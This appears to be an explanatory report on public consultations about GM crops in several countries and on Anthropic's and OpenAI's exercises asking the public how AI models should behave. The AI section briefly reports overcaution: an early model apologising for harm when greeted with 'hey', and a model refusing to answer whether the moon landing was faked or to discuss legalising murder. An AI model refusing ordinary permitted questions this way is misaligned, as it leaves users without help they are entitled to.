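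In November 2009 Britain's Food Standards Agency appointed a steering group for a public dialogue on GM food, with a budget of about £500,000. Two of its 13 members resigned within days of each other the following spring, before any members of the public had taken part.

Helen Wallace, director of the campaign group GeneWatch UK, left on 26 May 2010, according to GMWatch's *FSA set to waste half a million plus on PR exercise* (2010). Her letter called the plan "nothing more than a PR exercise on behalf of the GM industry". GMWatch's *New GM dialogue resignation welcomed* (2010) reports that she had found that a firm shortlisted to run the dialogue also did "reputation management" for the industry. This was a conflict of interest, although the agency could still have rejected the firm.

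Brian Wynne, the critic of the deficit model and the group's vice-chair, announced his resignation on 31 May. Lancaster University's *Resignation of Professor Brian Wynne from the Steering Group* (2010) gives his reasons. He did not accept that the agency was neutral about GM, and he objected to its chair, the former agriculture minister Lord Rooker, calling the public "anti-science" at a meeting with the group four days earlier. In interviews he said that the consultation was "rigged" to soften up public opinion, according to STEPS Centre's *The Limits of Sound Science* (2010). An agency spokeswoman told Fruitnet that it was "business as usual", since 11 members remained.

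The Food Standards Agency already had a poor reputation among critics of GM food. In May 2003 nine organisations, including the Women's Institutes and the trade union UNISON, had accused it of misrepresenting the public's views (GMWatch, *Food Standards Agency condemned again over GM bias*, 2003).

More direct evidence emerged after the resignations. Food Safety News' *UK Food Standards Agency on Hot Seat over GMOs* (2010) relays The Observer's report of emails between the agency and the Agricultural Biotechnology Council. The emails showed that the council had inserted key sentences strengthening the case for GM into an agency report on GM food and its regulation, and that these remained in the final version. Letting companies write part of the argument is much closer to capture than asking them about their market, which officials normally do. This is the best-documented sign of industry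 control in any of these cases, but it concerned a separate report, not the dialogue itself.

Officials said in June that the new government would decide whether the dialogue went ahead, and in September ministers announced that it would not continue as planned. The resignations must have made the dialogue harder to defend, but there had also been a general election and the government was cutting spending. Because the dialogue never reached the public, nobody can say whether its conclusions would have favoured the industry.

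Keeping an interested party's money out can also limit public involvement. In the Swedish consultation on mobile phones, the phone industry offered to pay for a second stage that would involve the wider public. The campaigners refused, and the organisers dropped the stage.

### The disputed jury in Andhra Pradesh

Sponsors other than governments and companies may also want a particular answer. In the summer of 2001, two British research institutes and several Indian partners held a citizens' jury called Prajateerpu, or "people's verdict", in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Most of the jurors were poor farmers, many of them women. They watched videos of three possible futures for farming in the state and questioned witnesses. The first future followed the state government's plan, Vision 2020, which included mechanised farming, GM crops and far fewer people working on the land. The second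 was based on organic crops for export, and the third on local self-reliance.

The jurors could combine parts of the different futures. They rejected GM crops and most of Vision 2020, and wanted communities to control their own farming.

Britain's Department for International Development, a major donor to the state, complained that the jury was unrepresentative and the evidence one-sided. Some of the Indian partners did oppose industrial farming and GM crops, and the organisers had chosen the three futures. The organisers pointed to safeguards such as an oversight panel, led by a retired Supreme Court judge, that watched the proceedings and considered them fair. The organisers had deliberately chosen mainly poor farmers, because the plan would affect them most and nobody had consulted them.

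This is a good reason for the choice of jurors, as long as readers take the verdict as the view of poor farmers and not of the whole state. It does not answer the complaint about steering. An oversight panel can judge whether witnesses get a fair hearing, but it cannot tell whether different videos would have led to a different verdict. A second jury with similar members but different partners could have tested that. The department was not neutral either, since the jury had rejected a programme the department was helping to support.

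### Are uncommitted citizens the right participants?

One defence against capture by campaigners is to recruit only people who have not taken sides, as the organisers of GM Nation? did for its narrow-but-deep groups. Evans and Plows give the most careful argument for this in *Discriminating Citizens*.

Evans and Plows divide a decision about technology into two phases. In the technical phase, people try to establish facts, such as whether a GM crop harms insects. Evans and Plows think anybody with relevant knowledge should take part in this phase, with or without a science degree. They count self-taught campaigners as experts, such as those they interviewed in Newcastle, who had learned genetics before protesting against a new research centre. These campaigners wrote essays for one another, including a doctor's introduction to the science, and met disabled activists who had already protested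 there.

In the political phase, people decide what to do, given the facts and the remaining uncertainty. Campaigners and biotechnologists have no more right to decide than anyone else, despite their expertise. Evans and Plows would leave the judgement to citizens' juries whose members start from "open-minded neutrality, if not actual ignorance" and then hear experts from all sides. On this view, having meetings full of committed people was a problem for GM Nation? only if the meetings were supposed to speak for ordinary citizens. The meetings were acceptable as a forum where experts of various kinds could state their case.

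The proposal treats campaigners and companies alike and makes capture harder because no organisation can pack the jury. But it depends on a clear line between technical and political questions, although Evans and Plows themselves accept that expert contributions always carry values. The dispute in Germany was largely about where to draw that line, and whoever draws it also decides who may speak about what.

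Levidow objects that GM Nation?'s screening kept better-informed citizens from representing the public. People often form firm opinions because they have thought about a subject, and by 2003 the British had been arguing about GM food for years. In the MORI survey, 49 per cent either supported or opposed it, so a jury of only undecided people would have left out about half the country.

Screening can also exclude people with a legitimate interest. European rules forbid organic farmers to use GM organisms, and most certifying bodies in Britain and Europe set their limit for GM content at the lowest detectable level, about 0.1 per cent, so an organic farmer whose neighbour plants GM maize could lose her certificate. The recruiters for the narrow-but-deep groups would have accepted her only if she said she had a completely open mind. Evans and Plows would let her explain to a jury how pollen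 gets into her crop, but the jurors deciding would not bear the loss.

Giving campaigners a vote would also give every interested group a reason to recruit voters. Courts handle this by letting the parties argue but not decide. But those parties can also call their own witnesses and appeal, and the critics in Germany had no comparable rights. The case for uncommitted jurors is much stronger when committed people help choose the question and the evidence. It is also enough to exclude people who work for an organised interest, rather than everyone with an opinion.

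The consultants who ran GM Nation?'s preparatory workshops reported that "powerful disagreements" broke out as soon as the group of people already active on GM began discussing substantive issues, while the other workshops mostly produced questions. An organiser needed to hear from both kinds of group to learn what the dispute was about.

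## Did the debates change what governments decided?

On 9 March 2004, eight months after the GM Nation? meetings ended, the British government rejected two GM crops because field trials had found that growing them harmed farmland wildlife. It accepted a third with conditions. Participants in the debate had opposed early planting of any GM crop, but ministers did not adopt that position. The third crop was never grown commercially, but only because the company that owned it abandoned it. Some other governments did follow public opinion, most clearly in Switzerland, where a vote was binding.

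### The promise to listen

According to Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, the government had promised only to take the views of lay people into account alongside those of its expert advisers. It did not say how much weight those views would carry, or which findings would lead to which decisions. When the debate's report came out in September 2003, Beckett, the minister responsible, said she would "reflect carefully" on it (FarmingUK's *Margaret Becket responds to GM Nation? report*), which did not commit her to act on its findings.

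In November 2003 the Commons committee that had examined the debate called it innovative and modestly successful in some areas, but overall an opportunity missed. It criticised the small budget, the tight deadline and the order of events. According to TSO's summary, the economic study, the science review and the farm-scale trial results all came out too late to inform the debate. The trial results appeared in October, three months after the last meeting. Ministers later based their decision mainly on these results, which participants had no chance to discuss.

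That October the MP Andrew George suggested looking further into the science, liability and commercial prospects, and then repeating the public consultation (Hansard (2003)), but the government did not do so.

### The decision of March 2004

The trials compared GM crops that tolerate weedkiller with conventional varieties of the same crops. According to a UK Parliament briefing, the weedkiller used on GM beet and spring oilseed rape worked so well that those fields had fewer weeds, fewer insects and fewer of the seeds that birds eat. The GM maize fields had more weeds than the conventional ones and, at certain times of year, more bees and butterflies.

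Beckett told the Commons that Britain would therefore oppose growing the GM beet and oilseed rape commercially anywhere in the European Union if farmers managed them as in the trials. She accepted the maize in principle, on two conditions. Farmers would have to grow it as in the trials, or in another way that did not harm the environment. The company would have to monitor weedkiller use on conventional maize, and provide new evidence if it wanted to renew its European approval after October 2006.

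The second condition responded to a dispute about atrazine, a weedkiller that the EU was phasing out and that farmers had used on much of the conventional maize in the trials. Critics said that GM maize had looked good only because the maize beside it had received an unusually destructive chemical. The Commons Environmental Audit Committee recommended against approval. Beckett made her statement four days after the committee's report came out, but a Cabinet sub-committee had taken the decision nearly a month earlier. According to the sub-committee's leaked minutes, quoted by the opposition MP John Whittingdale, the public was "unlikely to be receptive".

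Whittingdale asked why the government had held a debate if it was going to ignore the 90 per cent of the public who opposed the crops. Beckett replied that the AEBC, the advisory commission behind the debate, had wanted to explore the range of people's concerns and questions and had never intended a referendum (Hansard 2004). She was right that nobody had promised a vote, but the AEBC had also wanted an open process for deciding whether farmers could grow the trial crops.

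Beckett also told MPs that, according to an independent evaluation, public concern was perhaps not as deep and widespread as the debate's report suggested. This was a fair use of the national survey, and it shows how poor recruitment can reduce an exercise's influence. Self-selection gave ministers a good reason to discount the near-unanimous hostility in the questionnaires, but not the opposition to early planting, which the 77 recruited participants shared.

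### Why no farmer planted the maize

On 31 March, three weeks after the statement, Bayer CropScience dropped its plans to grow the maize, a variety called Chardon LL. The company welcomed the government's view that the maize was safe, but said it still did not know the details of the conditions. It expected "another open-ended period of delay" that would make a five-year-old variety unprofitable (Times Higher Education's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* (2004)). The environment minister, Elliot Morley, replied that the government had always meant to assess safety and then leave commercial viability to the market.

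In May, Morley told MPs that there would be no applications to grow GM crops in 2005 and possibly none in 2006. Participants in the debate therefore got the delay they wanted, but it came from a commercial decision that they had not made and the government had not intended.

In its statement, Bayer blamed regulation, not public opinion. A company would probably prefer that explanation to announcing that nobody wanted its product. Beckett had told the Commons that there was little if any demand for GM produce. Weak demand may well have influenced Bayer, but demand had been weak for years before the GM Nation? debate.

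### Was the influence minor or only indirect?

The debate's evaluators, Rowe and colleagues, judged its ultimate influence "minor" because the government based its policy on other concerns, with no clear input from the results. Morley insisted in the Commons that ministers had not ignored the public (Hansard).

Goodin and Dryzek also credit the debate with more influence than the evaluators did. In their account, the government wanted to move policy in favour of GM crops but failed, and it had to promise further action on labelling, consumer and farmer choice, and coexistence (growing GM and other crops in the same area without mixing them). They describe the debate as a market test, in which politicians learn whether they can sell a proposal to the public.

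The dates don't support this account very well. The new labelling rules were EU rules that took effect in April 2004, and several countries had been refusing to approve any more GM crops until the EU adopted the rules. Britain would have had to apply them even if GM Nation? had never taken place.

The case that the debate influenced policy on coexistence is a little stronger. The European Commission had told member states in July 2003 to protect non-GM crops, but governments still had to work out how. Beckett announced a code of practice with legal backing, and said the GM industry would have to fund any compensation for farmers who lost money. Participants in the debate had worried a great deal about contamination, so they may have strengthened this commitment. However, the AEBC had given similar advice in a separate report.

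The commitment also lost its force once there was no crop to regulate. The government consulted on detailed rules in 2006 and received 11,600 responses. After a year of analysis, the junior minister Phil Woolas said only that the plans should await "various developments". The Organic Research Centre's *GM crop policy is a farce* (2020), written from an organic farming perspective, reproduces his statement and calls the policy "wait and see".

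Retailers had begun dropping GM ingredients in 1998, and the debate gave them no reason to reverse that decision. The government's economic study found that retailers' policies, along with public attitudes, would limit any short-term benefit from growing GM crops in Britain. Seed companies could see this from what supermarkets would stock, without waiting for the Steering Board's report.

There is stronger evidence from elsewhere that public exercises can change companies' plans. Goodin and Dryzek report that Monsanto had to change its communications strategy after the hostile reception from the Australian panel in 1999. In Denmark, the biotechnology company Novo Nordisk reconsidered its research after the 1992 panel on the genetic engineering of animals, and wanted to concentrate on work more likely to win public approval, such as using animals to produce drugs. This was a larger change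 than Monsanto's because it affected what Novo Nordisk would make.

The evaluators' word "minor" seems right for the decisions of 2004. The debate may have made it harder for ministers to promote GM crops later, but nobody has produced documents showing that it led them to change a plan.

### Why the counterfactual is hard to establish

To measure a debate's influence, a researcher has to compare what the government did with what it would have done without the debate. What it would have done can't be observed, but an earlier plan sometimes gives a good idea of it. British ministers, however, did not publish a provisional decision on the GM crops before the debate began.

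GM crops faced several other obstacles in Britain. The trial results counted against two of the crops, the EU had approved no new GM crops since October 1998, supermarkets did not want them, and Bayer doubted that its maize would be profitable. All of these obstacles would have remained without the debate. In January 2004 Spain was the only one of the EU's 15 members growing GM crops, and only on a small scale. Even without knowing about GM Nation?, one would therefore have expected Britain to grow none.

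A dispute over hospitals in Leicester was easier to analyse because the health authority's original proposal is on record. In 1999 the authority proposed to concentrate planned care, such as rehabilitation, at Glenfield hospital, which would have meant moving a heart unit that local people had helped to pay for. About 150,000 people signed a petition against the plan. In March 2000 a citizens' jury heard witnesses for four days. It agreed that one hospital should specialise in planned care but chose a different hospital, and the authority accepted its choice. The petition might have forced a change anyway, but one of the administrators said that the jury had done more than anything else to end the impasse.

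Another difficulty is that the effects of an exercise can appear years later, after other events have also had time to influence policy. Rowe and colleagues published their main evaluation in February 2004, a month before Beckett's statement, and could study the process much more closely than its results. Michels and Binnema (2015) found that evidence on the impact of mini-publics was still scarce and that the impact appeared low. Researchers also disagree about what counts as impact. Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, note that some study the content of later national decisions, while others look for changes in how an administration works.

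### Eight ways a public exercise can matter

Goodin and Dryzek distinguish eight kinds of uptake, or ways the wider political system can respond to a mini-public. A mini-public may make policy itself, or its recommendations may enter the ordinary policy process. It may inform public debate, test whether the public would accept a proposal, or make a decision more legitimate. It may also give people the confidence and contacts to campaign, help them hold officials to account, or resist a sponsor's attempt to co-opt its critics.

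They designed the list for small groups of lay citizens, but most of it also fits inquiries, open hearings and referendums.

| Exercise | Formal link to the decision | Closest kind of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| France, panel of 1998 | Advice to parliament and government | Recommendations in the policy process |
| Australia, panel of 1999 | None | Informing public debate |
| New Zealand, Royal Commission of 2000–01 | Advice that the government had commissioned | Recommendations in the policy process |
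| Britain, GM Nation? in 2003 | A promise to listen | Market testing |
| Switzerland, vote of 2005 | Binding | Making policy |
| India, hearings of 2010 | Advice to the minister who would decide | Recommendations in the policy process, and legitimacy |

The French panel reported in June 1998, during the football World Cup in France, and the media soon lost interest. That summer the government suspended approvals of GM oilseed rape and beet, which can cross with wild relatives, but continued to allow GM maize. This was close to the panel's position of accepting GM crops under conditions. In September France's highest administrative court suspended the approval of a GM maize, partly because the company's application contained too little information about a gene for antibiotic resistance. The panel had asked for an end to the use of such genes, but the court was ruling on a case brought by Greenpeace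 and had no duty to consider the panel's report.

In June 1999 France joined the countries blocking new European approvals, although three years earlier it had cast the only vote for a GM maize. This change was in line with what the panel wanted, and the panel may have contributed to it. But the Greens had also entered the government in 1997, and opposition to GM food was growing across Europe, so the French case does not show that the panel changed the policy.

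### New Zealand's Royal Commission

New Zealand held a much larger inquiry, through an independent Royal Commission that the government set up in May 2000. The main research and commercial organisations agreed not to apply to release GM organisms in the meantime. The commission received more than 10,000 submissions, held 15 public meetings and 28 workshops with Māori, and surveyed 1,153 people by telephone. It also held 12 weeks of formal hearings, at which 107 groups and individuals with a special interest could speak, according to the Ministry for the Environment's *Royal Commission on Genetic Modification*.

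The Royal Commission on Genetic Modification reported that most people were comfortable with medical uses but that many strongly opposed other uses. It nevertheless recommended a strategy of "preserving opportunities" by proceeding cautiously with GM, and rejected both a GM-free New Zealand and unrestricted use. So before the government made any decision, the commission had already rejected the position of people who had written in to oppose all GM crops.

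The government accepted the strategy but not all the proposals for carrying it out. In October 2001 it lifted a 16-month ban on field trials and said it would prohibit commercial releases for two more years (Reuters, 2001). The environment minister, Marian Hobbs, added that nobody would grow GM food in the country for the foreseeable future (New Zealand Government, *Win-win for environment and research*, 2001). The commission had not recommended a ban on commercial releases, and the NZ Herald warned that an indefinite one would make a travesty of the commission's work.

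On this point the government's view was closer to that of the people who had sent submissions to the commission than to the commission's own. The submissions may have persuaded the government, but it also depended on the Green Party's support in parliament, which gave it another reason to delay.

McGuinness, Versteeg and White (2008), in *Review of the Forty-Nine Recommendations of the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification*, checked what had become of the recommendations after seven years. The government had fully implemented 20, partly implemented 12, and not implemented 17. It had created a council on bioethics but no parliamentary commissioner for biotechnology. It had fully implemented only two of the ten recommendations on moving from a GM-free country to one with GM crops.

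This record is unusually thorough, but a government can implement a recommendation without having been influenced by it. For example, the commission recommended leaving the law on liability unchanged for the time being, and the government agreed. The law would presumably have stayed the same without the commission. To estimate influence, a researcher would have to leave out such recommendations and anything else officials were already planning.

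### India's hearings and Switzerland's vote

In October 2009 India's regulatory committee approved Bt brinjal, an aubergine with a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to an insect pest. It would have been the country's first GM food crop. Before making a final decision, the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, held public hearings in seven cities in January and February 2010. About 8,000 people attended. On 9 February he announced a moratorium, which was still in force 15 years later.

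India provides better evidence of influence than Britain does, because the regulator had already approved the crop and the same minister both listened to the public and made the decision. But besides the hearings, Ramesh cited disagreement among scientists, the objections of state governments, and the lack of any urgent need for the crop. He may have had doubts before the first hearing and used the public's opposition to justify a decision he already favoured. If so, the hearings made the moratorium more legitimate but did not cause it.

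The hearings were often noisy and, like the GM Nation? meetings, open to anyone, so the participants were self-selected and not a representative sample of the country. The hearings still influenced the decision, or at least gave it support. An unrepresentative exercise can have great influence if the person in charge wants to act on it.

In Switzerland, campaigners collected enough signatures to force a national vote on a five-year ban on commercial GM farming. The government and parliament recommended rejecting the ban, but on 27 November 2005, 55.7 per cent of voters accepted it, with a majority in every canton. The ban became part of the constitution, and parliament has since extended it several times.

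The vote clearly changed the law, because the authorities had opposed the ban and then had to impose it. Its effect on farming is harder to judge, since few Swiss farmers or retailers had shown any wish to grow or sell GM food. The result also left out much of what deliberation can reveal. A voter who disliked multinational companies and one who feared for wild plants both voted yes, and nobody could tell from the count what either would have accepted instead.

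When British Columbia considered changing its electoral system, the government promised in advance to hold a referendum on any new system that a citizens' assembly recommended. In 2004 an assembly of 160 randomly selected citizens heard evidence for months and recommended one. The government kept its promise, so the assembly determined what the public voted on, but the proposal did not pass.

### What an exercise needed in order to matter

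A debate's influence depended first on whether the person receiving its conclusions could act on them and had not already decided. The New South Wales government paid for a citizens' jury on refundable deposits for drinks containers. The premier had reportedly already assured the drinks industry that he would not introduce a law, whatever the jury recommended, so better recruitment or evidence could not have made the jury influential.

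It also helped if decision-makers had to respond in public. Members of Denmark's parliament are expected to answer the recommendations of consensus conferences, although no law requires it. After conferences in the late 1980s, parliament restricted genetic screening by employers and insurers and banned irradiating any food except dry spices. Goodin and Dryzek cite these laws as examples of direct influence but concede that parliament might have passed them anyway. They were also looking for successes, so their examples can't show how often mini-publics succeed.

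It also mattered when the public was consulted and how specific its answer was. Leicester's jury met while the health authority was unable to decide, and it named a hospital. GM Nation? reported before the trial results were out, and mainly found that people were uneasy and wanted to wait. Ministers could agree with much of that and still approve the maize.

The strongest evidence comes from exercises that reversed a recorded position, as in Switzerland, Leicester and, less certainly, India. For France, Denmark, New Zealand's ban on releases and Britain's coexistence plans, the only evidence is that a policy resembled what people had asked for. Political allies probably explain part of the resemblance in several of these cases, since a minister who already wants to be cautious will find a cautious report useful.

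### New rules for gene-edited crops

In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited crops fell under the GM laws, even if they contained no gene from another species. Many plant scientists objected. After Britain left the EU, its government began to change the rules for England.

In 2021 the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) held a consultation open to anyone. Defra's chief scientific adviser, Gideon Henderson, called for a new public debate on GM crops. Stilgoe suspected that Henderson mainly wanted a different answer from last time. A review Stilgoe had led of British dialogues on GM crops since 1994 found that people had consistently asked who owned the technology and who would benefit. He expected people to care more about what gene editing was for than about how the law classified it.

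Defra's consultation was mostly about whether gene-edited organisms should stay under the GM rules. Nearly nine in ten of the individuals who replied, and a majority of the businesses, wanted them to. The government decided otherwise. It could reasonably say that the respondents were self-selected, as ministers had said of GM Nation?, but it did not organise a national deliberation that would have avoided this problem.

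Parliament passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act in 2023, and the detailed rules for plants took effect in November 2025. They exempt plants from the GM regime if traditional breeding could have produced the same changes. Developers must notify the authorities, and their products appear on a public register, but shops do not have to label the food.

The Food Standards Agency held workshops with consumers in 2021, and most participants wanted labels. The agency had asked ordinary people about a specific rule before officials wrote it, which the organisers of GM Nation? never managed to do, but the rule still did not require labels. Officials argued that nobody could reliably test for a change that might also have arisen naturally. That is a real obstacle to enforcement, although labels could be based on records in a register instead of tests.

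The EU has moved in the same direction. In December 2025 negotiators for its governments and parliament agreed to treat many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones, with formal votes to follow in 2026. Seed would carry a label so that farmers could avoid gene-edited varieties, but food would not. Plants edited to tolerate weedkiller or produce a known insecticide would stay under the stricter rules.

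Environmental groups had campaigned for these exceptions, which cover the kinds of crop that Europeans had objected to most in the 1990s. The German citizens' panel of 2019 had suggested judging the product and not the technique, but plant scientists had been asking for such rules since before the panel met. These similarities therefore do not show that public deliberation influenced the law. The European Commission consulted the public online in 2022 before it proposed the law. It also began holding citizens' panels that year, on food waste, virtual worlds and study abroad, but did not hold one on gene editing.

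## How have AI companies asked the public how models should behave?

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, then trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. One of the participants' ideas was later used in a product. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to contentious questions, and used the rankings to revise some of its rules. Employees of both companies still write the rules and decide what goes into them.

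### How 1,000 Americans drafted a constitution

In 2023, Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude was a list of 58 principles. Employees had compiled it from sources such as the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and from their own experience with language models. Anthropic acknowledged in its post *Collective Constitutional AI* that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values.

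Anthropic ran the exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that tries out ways for the public to influence technology. Anthropic already trained its models on written principles, so a text written by the public could go straight into training. This was what attracted CIP, according to its *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*.

The organisers first had to decide which public to ask. They considered advertising on social media, or starting from groups such as Black in AI and letting members bring in others. They settled on a sample of American adults, and a survey company recruited 1,002 people who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The research paper on the exercise, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), reports that the organisers could not balance the sample by race because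 the company's tools did not record it.

Recruits also had to have read news about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family in recent months. In earlier trials without this requirement, people were confused and submitted statements unrelated to AI.

Participants used a version of Polis, a website for voting on short statements. The organisers told them that a team of AI researchers would train a chatbot on the resulting rules. Participants saw one statement at a time and chose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After 30 votes, they could write statements for others to vote on. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, including seven from Anthropic's existing principles.

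People submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The organisers' average of 34 is the number of votes per statement, not per person. CIP's moderators removed statements that were offensive, meaningless, repetitive or off the subject, and some that a constitution could not put into effect, which left 275.

Polis largely avoids the main limit of an ordinary survey because participants write most of the statements themselves. Participants in this exercise could read a page of frequently asked questions, but they had no group discussions and no experts to question. The exercise was therefore closer to a survey whose respondents write the questions than to a consensus conference.

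### How the votes became principles

The organisers did not simply take the statements with the most votes, because a large group could then have outvoted a small one every time. Software compared how people had voted and divided them into two groups with different opinions. Each statement then received a score for what the organisers call group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

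Suppose group A has 800 members and group B has 200. If 86 per cent of each group agree with a statement, its score is 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. If 95 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B agree with a second statement, 86 per cent of all participants still agree with it, but its score is only 0.48. The formula counts only agreement, so a "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree".

The organisers found 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until these also contained 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent support in each to pass, and slightly fewer than half of the 275 statements passed. The organisers had no theoretical reason for this cut-off. They chose it because they wanted the two documents to be comparable and did not know whether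 the training would work with a much longer text.

Staff then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. Several people merged the statements independently, then settled their differences. The table shows what happened to some of the proposals.

| What participants proposed | What became of it |
|---|---|
| "AI should be respectful" | It became "Choose the response that is most respectful" |
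| Three statements against racism, sexism or discrimination | Staff combined them into one principle |
| "Never sexually harass" | Moderators turned it into a full sentence before people voted |
| AI should report illegal activity | Moderators removed it because the model could not report anything |
| "AI should be an ordained minister" | Too few people agreed |
| Individual liberty should come before collective welfare | The two groups disagreed |
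| The common good should come before individual rights | The two groups disagreed |

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) gives the finished text and compares it with the company's own constitution. Anthropic also released the anonymised votes, so outsiders can try other cut-offs for including statements.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on balanced, objective information, and on being easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, such as being friendly, whereas Anthropic's list focused more on discouraging bad behaviour. One public principle closely resembled the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm.

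Participants agreed on most statements. Huang and colleagues scored how divisive each statement was as one minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median score was 0.25, equivalent, for example, to 80 per cent agreeing and 5 per cent disagreeing.

Such wide agreement is easier to reach on general statements than on particular cases. Almost anyone can support a rule that an AI should be respectful, but the same people may disagree about whether a respectful AI, when asked how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous, would give the number or first ask why the user wants to know.

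### Did the public's constitution change the model?

Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own constitution, which it called the Standard constitution. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, relies on revised sample answers and a grader that uses the constitution.

Both models had the same underlying data, the same number of training steps and the same random starting values, so any consistent difference between them should come from the constitutions. This is a better comparison than any researcher studying the GM debates had.

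The training was harder than the team had expected. When someone typed "hey", an early version of the model generated an apology that described its previous responses as inappropriate and harmful. The team had used too many examples that rewarded harmlessness, so it gave those examples less weight.

The finished models performed much alike on standard tests:

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
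|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language, per cent correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics, per cent correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the reply they preferred. Elo points, which chess players also use, convert such choices into a rating. If one model is d points ahead of another, raters should prefer it in this share of comparisons:

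1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 22 Elo points in harmlessness means raters would be expected to prefer the leading model 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Huang and colleagues call the difference only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference.

The clearest result came from a test of social bias, which measures whether a model falls back on a stereotype when it lacks the information to answer a question. The Public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, religion and nationality. Anthropic describes the overall difference as small. The improvement was especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility.

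The team also gave both models questions from American opinion surveys. Both models' answers were closer to liberals' than to conservatives', and using a different constitution did not change this. The Public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of every political group than the other model's were, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often, which is a plausible result of training a model to be impartial.

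The Public model more readily took a position on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was a fake, it explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. The Public model also argued against legalising murder when asked about it, whereas the Standard model tended to refuse to discuss it. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences between the constitutions, so the examples don't show how often the models differed.

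The team could not directly measure how closely a model followed its constitution. It also trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic later called a likely mistake. Some of the public's principles had little to do with any of those prompts, so the model had few chances to learn them. The experiment may therefore understate how much difference the public's text could make.

### What reached a released product

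Anthropic never released the Public model. When it launched the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it added one principle from the exercise to Claude's constitution, that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic had published most of the other principles in May 2023, before the public voted, according to *The Claude 3 Model Family* (Anthropic, 2024).

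This change was small, but the evidence that the public caused it is better than the evidence of public influence in most of the GM debates. The earlier constitution was on record, the new principle is easy to identify, and Anthropic said where it came from. Anthropic might have thought of such a principle anyway, although its employees had left it out of the earlier constitution.

The principle Anthropic chose, accessibility, was uncontroversial, and the bias test had already shown a benefit that seemed to come from it. Adopting the public's stronger emphasis on objectivity and impartiality would have been a larger change to how Claude talked about disputed subjects, and Anthropic did not credit the exercise with any change of that kind.

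### OpenAI's grants and first studies

OpenAI began in 2023 by offering people outside the company ten grants of $100,000 to experiment with democratic ways to decide what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes how Huang and Siddarth, who had founded CIP that year, opened the company's discussion series on the subject. The grants were for developing methods, and OpenAI did not commit to adopting any rules that resulted.

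While preparing the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, first published in 2024, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and some proposed rules. OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that early results "directly informed some modifications", but did not say which. It also conceded that the studies did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives.

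### Ranking answers instead of writing rules

OpenAI reported a fuller study that August in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, and others in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India and Kenya. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

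OpenAI selected prompts on which reasonable people might want different answers, and prepared four answers to each. It used a model to write three of the answers, to cover a range of realistic opinions, and took the fourth from GPT-4o, one of its existing models. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking, scored the answers against preset criteria and added criteria of their own. Each person did this for five to 20 prompts. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec, which is long, or to propose principles.

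This method avoids the difficulty with general principles, because a person choosing between four answers about a contested political subject has to decide what being objective means in that case.

OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers so that it could compare people's preferences with its rules. It gave this model, which it called the Model Spec Ranker, the text of the Spec and instructions simply to apply it. If participants' favorite answer was the one the model ranked last, either the Spec called for something they did not want or the model had misinterpreted the Spec.

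An example in the Model Spec shows how such a conflict could arise. A user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Spec, the model should write the plan, and demanding an ethical justification first is a violation. If most participants had preferred the answer that demanded a justification, the ranker's choice would have differed from the public's, and OpenAI would have had to consider whether to change the rule.

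On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. How impressive this is depends on what OpenAI counted. If it counted the pairs of answers that a person and the ranker put in the same order, random rankings would agree on half of them on average. Each set of four answers contains six pairs, so a typical person would then disagree with the ranker on roughly one pair per set.

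Part of the agreement may be due to the model that did the ranking rather than the Spec. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking, which had already learned from data on human preferences, and the company accepts that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. Some rules leave a lot to interpret, such as the statement that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum.

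OpenAI also had GPT-5 Thinking grade how relevant each conversation was to each section of the Spec, to see where people disagreed with the rules. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and admitting uncertainty. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

### How OpenAI turned disagreements into proposals

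A disagreement over four answers is not yet a rule. OpenAI tried two ways of getting from one to the other.

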